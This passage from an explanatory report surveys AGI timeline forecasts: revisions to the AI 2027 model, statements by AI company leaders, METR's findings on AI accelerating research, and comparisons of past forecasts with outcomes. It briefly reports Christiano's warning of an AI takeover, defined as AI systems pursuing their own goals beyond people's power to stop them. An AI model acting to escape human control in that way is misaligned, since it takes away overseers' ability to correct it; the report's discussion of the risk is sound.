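The sharpest disagreement was about faster-than-exponential growth, which had a 45% chance in the original model. If the first doubling takes 5.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches 6,000 hours in 40 months, compared with 69 months if every doubling takes 5.5 months. The horizon becomes infinite after 55 months, because the shrinking doubling times add up to a finite total.

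Lifland defends the infinite horizon in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. An AI that was better than people at tasks of every length would have no length at which it started to fail, so its horizon would be infinite by definition. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible with a finite amount of computation, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

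Lifland's second argument is that very long projects depend mostly on the same skills: planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. Going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks should therefore take less new learning than going from one-minute to two-minute tasks.

The first argument is hard to fault, but it doesn't show when the acceleration begins. The acceleration could start when the horizon reaches an hour, or only when it reaches a century, long after passing any target that matters for coding. The second argument gives a reason to expect it earlier, but relies on a much less certain claim about how AI systems learn to plan. Lifland conceded that the original reasoning was underdeveloped but still concluded that 45% had been too low.

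titotal had also tested the model by running it backward, and it fitted the past poorly. The authors blamed this mostly on the bug. With the bug fixed, the faster-than-exponential version matched past horizons much better, while the exponential version matched them worse. They admitted that this was luck, since they had not run the test before publishing. They also cautioned against relying on it too heavily, because METR's trend is noisy and joins together three sets of tasks with different properties.

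### Coding speed and revenue

By the summer of 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had conceded a more basic problem in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*: it was unclear which time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. They added two other ways of setting the target.

The one they prefer uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolate the excess over 1:

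months to an automated coder = doubling time × log₂[(target uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts the date in May 2028.

The target is easier to justify than a time horizon, but the present uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated an uplift of 4 in an internal survey, which may well be too high. Raising the uplift from 1.2 to 4, with the other inputs unchanged, shortens the calculated wait from 33 months to 13.

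The other new method relates the leading AI company's revenue to its models' capability, then relies on a guess about how much revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power the company uses to serve customers.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs for all three and the same larger model turned each into a date. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says its authors may have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs.

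The three forecasters still disagreed widely about when the automated coder would arrive. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of arrival by April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance by October 2070. Lifland had moved the model's forecast later to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data.

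### The autumn 2026 update

Less than three months later the project moved its dates again, after METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast being plausible, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. The earlier period ran from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

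In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been (about 2 to the power of 0.8). The same calculation gives only about 1.2 at the bottom of METR's range. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November 2026.

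The team then estimated the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research work is automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in the speedup gained per point of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
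| Existing model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

For the last method, the team ran its model many times with different inputs and discarded every run that did not match METR's estimate. The February date therefore rests on combinations of inputs that they had considered unlikely a few months before. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because the remaining runs accelerated more gradually. They looked into why the model had missed the speedup but found no firm answer. They warned that they had published quickly and might have made errors, though they doubted that these would change the main conclusions.

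All the authors now expect the superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. Their chances for TED-AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. The project's dates since 2025 are as follows:

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | August 2027 (time horizon method, Lifland's inputs) |
| Later in 2025 | Superhuman coder | November 2029 (same method, corrected) |
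| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo), 2032 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 (all authors) |
| November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The project now expects faster progress than it did when it published *AI 2027*, even though the dates in the table go out to 2029 and return to 2027. The 2027 date from April 2025 was for an AI that could write any code, while the new one is for an AI that could also replace the people who decide what to investigate. Kokotajlo's August 2026 forecast, which gave the superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, shows the size of the latest change.

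Others read METR's findings similarly. Cotra (2026) calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026) also shortened his timeline for the automation of AI research in *Updates from METR report*, but was more cautious about what would happen next. A twofold speedup rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would cancel out nearly all the benefit of extra AI labor, but in his opinion it does not rule out a shortage that starts to matter later, when AI is doing most of the research and the number of chips limits how many ideas it can test.

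The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later had doubts. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) suspects that Anthropic's researchers were moving faster partly because they had more computing power for experiments, so AI would account for less of the speedup. His main objection is to the step from the superhuman AI researcher to TED-AI. The AI Futures Project's model treats that step as more AI research, so anything that speeds up research brings both milestones closer. People with long timelines often expect other causes of delay, such as collecting data in fields where success is hard to measure. METR studied only AI research at one company, so its report gives them little reason to change their minds.

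The typical expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected about 20 years to pass between AI completing eight-hour software tasks and the arrival of AGI. In the AI Futures Project's forecasts, by contrast, AI could reach top-level ability in virtually every other field within months of automating AI research.

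## Statements by AI companies and individual researchers

The heads of AI companies and well-known researchers also give dates for AGI, usually in essays or interviews and seldom with a supporting calculation. Some have seen systems that nobody outside their company has used. Many would gain if the public believed powerful AI was close.

### What the companies have said

In March 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Core views on AI safety* that AI might have an impact comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, beginning "perhaps in the coming decade", or by about 2033. It also thought AI might match or exceed people at most intellectual tasks in the same period. Anthropic gave no numerical probability for either possibility, but it called its overall picture of rapid progress more likely than not.

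Anthropic was extrapolating from past progress. The computing power used to train the largest models had been growing tenfold a year, and in 2019 several of Anthropic's future founders had shown that larger models trained on more data improved predictably. At that time they could name obstacles that might stop progress, such as logical reasoning. By 2023 some of those obstacles had been overcome, and training a model still cost far less than building the Large Hadron Collider, so companies could spend much more. These trends are a reason to expect further progress, but they don't show how much progress human-level performance would take, so the "decade" was a judgment.

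Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a much more exact definition in October 2024. He dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI", which his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) defines as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can and work on a task by itself for weeks. The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. This is close to the AI Futures Project's demanding version of AGI. Amodei thought it "could come as early as 2026" but might also take much longer. The 2026 date is therefore the early end of a range, more like a date with a 10% chance of being met than a median estimate.

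Five months later, Anthropic cited the essay in support of a firmer claim. The White House had asked for ideas for a national AI plan, and Anthropic (2025) replied with a list of actions it wanted the government to take. In the announcement of this submission, which was meant to persuade the government to act, Anthropic wrote that it expected powerful AI "in late 2026 or early 2027" and attributed this to Amodei's essay. Amodei had said only that it was possible as early as 2026. Anthropic also loosened the definition slightly, from smarter than Nobel Prize winners to matching or exceeding them.

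Other company leaders had grown more confident in the meantime. In late 2024 OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, o1 and o3, which work through a problem before answering. The organization 80,000 Hours links the short timelines of early 2025 to these models. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was "now confident we know how to build AGI", but he gave no date. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected powerful capabilities within two to three years (early 2027 to early 2028). Anthropic's submission two months later gave an earlier window than he had.

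Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, shortened his estimate the most. In the autumn of 2024 he said AGI could arrive in as soon as ten years, and by January 2025 he thought it was probably three to five years away. Ten years was his minimum and three to five years his central estimate, so his view changed by more than the five to seven years between them.

OpenAI has since set a date for a narrower milestone, an automated AI researcher. Altman said in October 2025 that having one by March 2028 was an "internal goal", according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, and warned that the company might miss it. OpenAI repeated the March 2028 goal in September 2026, when it announced that it had reached an earlier target, an automated research intern. The goal shows what OpenAI is preparing for, and the company controls much of the money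 and computing power needed to meet it. But it is not quite a forecast, because a company can set a goal that it expects to miss.

| When | Who | Milestone | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Anthropic | Impact like that of the industrial revolution begins | Perhaps within a decade |
| Autumn 2024 | Hassabis | AGI | As soon as ten years |
| October 2024 | Amodei | Powerful AI | As early as 2026, or much later |
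| January 2025 | Hassabis | AGI | Probably three to five years |
| January 2025 | Amodei | Powerful capabilities | Two to three years |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| October 2025 and September 2026 | OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | Goal of March 2028 |

### People who have forecast more than once

Comparing forecasts by the same person over time avoids a problem with surveys and Metaculus, whose participants change. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts how 13 named people revised their forecasts between about 2023 and April 2026. The forecasts are for when machines can do most purely cognitive labor better, faster and more cheaply than people, though FutureSearch admits that fitting some of them to this definition was a stretch.

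Most of the 13 shortened their timelines up to early 2025. During the rest of that year, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford lengthened theirs, and only Benjamin Todd shortened his. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised a forecast moved it earlier.

FutureSearch included in its chart only people who had published at least two precise forecasts with ranges, and it notes that most famous people in AI never do this. These forecasters also tend to follow the same news and read each other's work, so several revisions in the same direction may all have the same cause.

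Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch AI, was one exception to the early shortening of estimates. FutureSearch's chart records his first estimate secondhand and does not give its wording. His colleague Ege Erdil also expected a long wait. In April 2025 the two appeared on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in an episode called "AGI is still 30 years away".

Erdil's earlier estimate is easier to compare with other people's because he, Kokotajlo and Cotra used the same definition in *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion. Each gave a median for the year when AI could automate 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely.

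| Forecaster | Employer in 2023 | Median wait | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | OpenAI | 4 years | 2027 |
| Cotra | Open Philanthropy | 13 years | 2036 |
| Erdil | Epoch AI | 40 years | 2063 |

Each of them had spent at least hundreds of hours on the question, yet the longest estimated wait was ten times the shortest. They probably disagreed about how far recent trends would continue and how much AI would speed up its own development. The definition or a lack of study can't explain the gap.

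In January 2026 the Irish Examiner reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors had moved their forecast for superintelligence to 2034, and Kokotajlo wrote that progress seemed somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. By November his median had probably returned to about where it was in 2023, since he had been more bullish than his co-authors and Lifland and colleagues gave chances as high as 65% for expert-level AI before 2028.

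Cotra's 2036 was already about four years earlier than the date she gave in 2022 for transformative AI, although the milestones differ. Her naive extrapolation from METR's findings in late 2026 shouldn't be read as a new median. The title of the 2025 podcast episode suggests a date in the 2050s for Erdil, still decades after the other two.

Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, also revised his expectations in both directions. Before 2025 he had seen fairly good arguments that AI would reach an eight-hour time horizon on METR's tasks by the summer of 2025. In August he concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, but without the large jumps he had thought possible. A 2026 post from Redwood Research then predicted considerably faster progress in 2026 than in 2025, although its author had previously expected it to be a bit slower. The change was partly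 because AI did much better than expected on programming tasks whose results are easy to check. The author had expected the time horizon on those tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's, not 20 times.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has kept his estimate for human-level AI near 2028 since 2011. His expected wait has therefore fallen steadily from 17 years to two, without the sudden shortening found in the surveys and on Metaculus.

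Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped to found the field, told *The New York Times* in May 2023 that he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or even longer, but that he no longer did. He said that month that he now expected it in 5 to 20 years, though without much confidence. The early end of that range is 2028, the same year as Legg's estimate.

### The autumn of 2026

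METR's report on Anthropic, published in early November 2026, prompted another round of revised estimates. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that month, Hinton said that superintelligence was closer than expected (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). The invited speaker was Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, now heads the Alignment Research Center, and had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September.

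Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals make the decisions that matter on Earth, and people can no more stop them than one person could stop the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He also called the previous three to six months extremely alarming to people who had followed the field closely (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*).

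Forecasts of an AI takeover differ from forecasts of AGI because a takeover requires people to lose control of AI as well as AI becoming capable enough. Christiano separated the two in an interview a few days later (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), speaking for himself and not for OpenAI. He gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow down. He puts the risk of a takeover in that year at around 10%, and significantly higher if developers go ahead at full speed without precautions.

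A one-in-three chance within a year implies a median of about 20 months, in the summer of 2028, if the chance stays the same in each following year. On the same podcast in 2023, Christiano gave a 15% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040 of AI powerful enough to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that would capture most of a star's energy. That is a more extreme milestone than superintelligence, but the difference is unlikely to explain all of the change in his estimate.

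Patel shortened his own estimate at the same time. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was "at least the better part of a decade" away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He then expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

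Patel's argument starts from mathematics, where AI went from barely solving high-school competition problems in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Toby Ord objects that AI is automating proofs but has shown very little ability to ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel agrees, but thinks this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand concepts, and a proof is only part of that. An AI company mostly wants to know whether a change makes a model better or cheaper to train, and it can test this by experiment even if nobody understands why the change works.

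He adds that many advances in AI combine existing ideas. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, appeared in 2017, but Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher he knows, believes people could have invented it two years earlier from parts they already had. A system that can run without rest and draw on every neighboring field might find many such combinations.

The comparison is weaker for checking results. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, while testing an idea for training a model may require a large and expensive run. The chip shortage that Davidson considers possible could therefore slow AI research in a way that it would not slow mathematics.

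Few of these people gave 2027 as their most likely year for superintelligence, but that year made headlines. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported on experts who thought superintelligent AI might arrive "as soon as next year". Like Amodei's "as early as 2026", this describes the early end of a forecast. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that timelines should shorten but worried that some people now treated superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

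### People who expect a slower change

Some people who accept the evidence of faster AI research still expect a longer wait for AGI. Karthik Tadepalli thinks people are updating their views too quickly. He has doubts about the jump from automated research to expert-level AI in every field, and these apply equally to Patel's forecast. The researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of change in people and organizations will determine how soon AI transforms society.

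*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) divides the outlook of Patel and Kokotajlo into three claims: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives. Each claim covers both what will happen and how fast. A skeptic can accept that all three will happen but expect them to take longer, and delays at each stage would add up. Tadepalli mainly doubts the second claim, while Kapoor and his colleagues doubt the speed of the third.

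Other skeptics argue from their experience at work. A reader of Patel's essay who uses AI in his job every day told him that he saw nothing like this. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel largely accepts the observation. He had argued for a year and a half that AI models are less useful because they lack basic learning abilities, and he still thinks it naive to expect a system such as GPT-6 to take over all white-collar work. But his forecast depends on automated research producing much better systems. An office worker's experience is therefore weak evidence about whether he is right, although it would count against anyone who thought AGI had already arrived. Wiblin likewise reports signs that AI is beginning to build itself, but says it still struggles to run a business.

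Another argument for a distant date relies on multiplying probabilities. Suppose that AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost by some year only if ten things go right, including better algorithms, cheap enough chips and no major war. If each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all ten is about 11% (0.8¹⁰). The result depends heavily on the inputs, rising to 35% at 90% per step and 60% at 95%. People who multiply long lists of probabilities also tend to forget that success at one step can make the next much more likely, as when AI that is good at research helps to design the chips, or that there may be a way around a step that fails.

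### The incentive to promote

Critics of the companies explain short timelines as hype. The technology critic Paris Marx describes stories of an AI apocalypse as a "science fictional storyline" that promotes AI companies' products and draws attention away from more ordinary harms, according to wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*. On this view, people who believe AI might end the world in 2028 will think it is already impressive in 2026 and probably worth investing in.

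Amodei had anticipated part of this charge. He explained in 2024 that Anthropic says relatively little about AI's benefits because it does not want to look like a propagandist, and that too much "talking your book", or promoting what you have a stake in, is bad for the soul. This doesn't answer Marx, who thinks warnings are advertising too. Marx's theory would also predict the change from "could come" to "we expect" in Anthropic's message to the White House.

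wennerberg replies that the researchers mean what they say. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, which would be a strange way to sell a product. Jacob Coxon resigned from the company over the dangers of the race to build more powerful models, as Gibbs reports. Christiano wants the companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models from theft, which would hardly help OpenAI's sales.

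People at AI companies who sincerely believe their forecasts may still be biased. People who think that AGI is close are more likely to join an AI company, and once there they mix with others who agree. In 2023 Anthropic acknowledged that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development", and noted that almost everyone who had claimed to be working on one of the biggest developments in history had been wrong.

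On the whole, forecasters' dates follow their incentives only loosely. In 2025 Amodei moved his date later, although an earlier one would have been better publicity. Kokotajlo gave his four-year median while he worked at OpenAI, and he holds roughly the same view now that he has left and wants companies to slow down, although his reputation is also at stake as the best-known contributor to *AI 2027*. Besiroglu and Erdil launched Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, in the same month that they discussed AGI being 30 years off, although a nearer date would have been easier to pitch to investors. Todd, who had been accused of buying into company hype, scored recent forecasts and found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic.

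### What insiders know

Insiders' main advantage is that they see new models and internal measurements months before anyone else. Patel cites figures that Anthropic and OpenAI released in September 2026. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most heavily went from about $1,000 of use a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic's figure depends on what the company means by "led". The OpenAI figure measures only how much AI the researchers used, not whether it produced useful results.

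A METR team spent three months inside Anthropic, which gave outsiders a more independent check on the company's claims. Mowshowitz thought many of the revisions that followed were overdue, and asked why anyone had needed METR's team before believing what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying. One answer is that outsiders can't easily tell a company's description of its own progress from marketing until someone else has looked at the evidence.

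METR's findings support what insiders had been saying about the pace of AI research, which they can observe directly. But AI companies have no internal record of how fast work in fields such as medicine or law is being automated. Forecasts of AGI depend on those fields too, and an engineer at Anthropic may know little more than an outsider about how long automating them will take.

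## How past forecasts compare with what happened

Most AGI forecasts are for years that have not come yet, so nobody can rank the forecasters by accuracy. A few old predictions have failed, such as Herbert Simon's 20-year forecast from 1965. A single event can't show that a median date was a bad forecast, because someone who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 also gives it a 50% chance of arriving later. Testing median dates requires many forecasts of different events, about half of which should happen before their median dates and half after if the forecasts are good.

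The people who forecast AGI have also forecast many smaller things that can already be checked, including particular tasks, company revenue and scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of problems for comparing AI systems). A check made soon after the forecasts will find more events that came earlier than predicted than events that came later, even if the forecasters had no bias. This is because an event predicted for 2054 could happen early in any year before then, but nobody can know it is late until 2054 has passed.

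### Tasks in the researcher surveys

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander checked the 32 tasks in the 2016 AI Impacts survey against what AI could do by 2023. Six had come earlier than the researchers' median date and six later, which is about what good median estimates should produce. The only result outside the researchers' 90% confidence range was that AI still couldn't beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds.

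The most striking success was the forecast of when AI would be able to write a high-school history essay. The median answer was 2023, the year Alexander says AI achieved this, but the survey's published average was 2026. The forecast was therefore either exactly right or three years too late, depending on how the researchers' answers are combined.

The dates also look more like round numbers of years than calculations. Of the 32 median dates in Alexander's table, 15 are 2026, exactly ten years after the survey, including those for all six tasks that came early. In the 2022 survey, which used the same tasks, 16 of the 32 dates are 2027, exactly five years ahead.

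The 2022 answers did much worse. Alexander found that nine of the tasks had happened within about a year, and researchers had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. All nine came earlier than expected, but any task completed by then would have, because the earliest date on the list was 2024.

AI had already done some of the tasks before the survey went out. It had been able to write simple Python programs, such as one that sorts a list, since 2021, but the median respondent expected this in 2025. A poker program had beaten top professionals in 2019, but respondents expected that in 2027. They may have assumed that the survey wouldn't ask about something already done. That can't explain their forecasts for five other tasks, which AI first accomplished when ChatGPT came out three months after the survey. Respondents had expected those tasks to take five, four, five,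 ten and nine years.

Alexander suspects that people pick a wait that sounds right for the difficulty of a task, whatever year it is. In both surveys, researchers expected easy-sounding tasks to take about three years, middling ones five to ten and hard ones about 50. The surveys were six years apart, and the typical date moved three years later. If Alexander is right, the good score for 2016 owed a lot to luck, because five to ten years happened to be a good guess for the middling tasks that year. By 2022, AI could already do some of those tasks or was months away. The researchers expected AI to master Angry Birds first in the 2022 survey, and the correlation between the order they expected and the order in which AI mastered the tasks was only 0.1 to 0.2.

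### Forecasts for the end of 2025

A survey by AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends, is a fairer test. Nearly all of its questions had the same deadline, 31 December 2025, so forecasts that were too fast were as easy to spot as those that were too slow. Epoch AI analyzed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The 421 respondents were enthusiasts who came mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and most of those with experience in AI had five years or less.

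| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software issues | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
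| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Forecasters overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores and public concern. They underestimated everything else, slightly for RE-Bench and FrontierMath and greatly for Cybench and revenue. Some had guessed that AI companies would avoid publishing high Cybench scores because these would suggest that their models were good at hacking.

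The median FrontierMath forecast was accurate, but it combined forecasts that were too low with others that were too high. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) explains that OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored much higher than earlier models, partway through the survey. People who answered before the announcement were around 30% too low, and those who answered afterward were around 10% too high.

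The forecasts were least accurate on revenue. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure for OpenAI, from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Revenue then grew 4.8-fold in a year, but many respondents expected it to only double or triple, so even the correct starting figure would have led them to forecast $19.2 billion at most.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. Epoch AI found that behind the 30% forecast, many respondents had wrongly believed that models would not give non-experts meaningful help, though the outcome alone doesn't make the forecast a mistake.

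Respondents could also give ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the outcome. Across the seven questions in the table, about 77% of these ranges did, which is close to the ideal 80%. The share was 87% for SWE-bench Verified and 58% for revenue. Respondents judged their uncertainty about benchmarks well but were overconfident about revenue.

### The pace of AI 2027

The *AI 2027* scenario contains dozens of dated details that anyone can check. In February 2026, two of its contributors, Lifland and Kokotajlo, published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They gave each measurable prediction a pace of 1 if events were on schedule, or 0.5 if they were moving half as fast. Overall, events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Later data raised that figure to about 75% in July, and in August the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put it at 70–90%.

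The total combines predictions that differed widely in accuracy. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, a little above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, whereas in the scenario AI companies were worth that much by June.

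Some of the scores depend on choices the graders made. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories raises the February figure from 65% to 75%, although Lifland and Kokotajlo think this is a worse measure. METR's 80% time horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of their April 2025 model, but 0.66 times as fast as the curve they published, which contained an error.

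At 65% of the scenario's pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, rather than happening within 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they estimated that it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030 instead.

In February, AI's speedup of AI research was behind the scenario, mainly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speedup was five months ahead of the scenario. This speedup matters more than the other measures because faster research drives everything that happens later in the scenario. It is also among the hardest to measure, as METR's wide range for Anthropic showed.

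### Forecasts for 2026

In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by several groups. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it by less. Only the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

The comparison includes Todd's forecasts, most of which come from the LEAP panel that Todd joined in August 2025. Todd's forecasts were higher than most of the panel's on both benchmarks below.

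| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
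| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Three of Todd's five formal forecasts were within the stated range or on course to be. The other two, for the benchmarks, predicted much too little progress. Todd gives two reasons. First, it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast a rate midway between the old trend and the new one. Second, Todd mistakenly extrapolated by adding percentage points. On a hard benchmark, going from 2% to 4% can take about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. A forecaster who sees a rise from 2% to 4% and adds the same two points to 10% will expect 12%, when the trend leads to 20%.

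Todd was writing in October, when a forecast for the end of 2026 could already have proved too slow but could not yet have proved too fast. Todd's own median forecast was that the leading AI companies would reach $225 billion in revenue by December, which may turn out to be too fast, since it is more than double what OpenAI and Anthropic had reached in July.

The AI Digest survey did not have this problem, and its forecasts were still too low on most questions. In an earlier study published by Open Philanthropy, forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had also underestimated progress on benchmarks. Metaculus users are less accurate on AI than on other subjects. In an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions that Alexander cites, their forecasts easily beat Laplace's rule of succession, but their advantage was only about 70% as large on the 56 AI questions.

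### Mathematics

Forecasters made their largest known error in mathematics. In 2016 the median researcher expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top journals in 2066, the latest date for any of the 32 tasks. By 2023, according to Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast was 22 years for such theorems and 27 years, or about 2050, for solving a long-unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Researchers expected machines to be able to wire a new house ten years before solving such a problem. When asked which occupations would be among the last automated, they named computer and mathematical jobs more often than any other category, well ahead of health care and management.

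Todd reports that the December 2024 survey gave a date of 2054 for a prize-level problem, so the expected wait had grown slightly, from 27 years to about 29.

Other groups gave earlier dates. In 2025 the LEAP experts forecast an easier milestone, in which AI only had to solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help to solve one. Murphy and colleagues report that the experts' median chance of this was 60% by 2040, and that they gave 10% by 2027. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts put the chance by 2040 at 81% or more and another quarter put it at 30% or less. The 17 people who answered Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) gave a median date of December 2035 for an AI working independently whose proof appears in a peer-reviewed journal. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the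 few people to predict it, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy".

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that OpenAI released an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 and 377 more mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a function that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Both are among the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the Riemann hypothesis had been the most famous open question in mathematics.

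Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines long and has no readable version. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks that is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Volunteers checked the proof within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independently written programs found every step valid.

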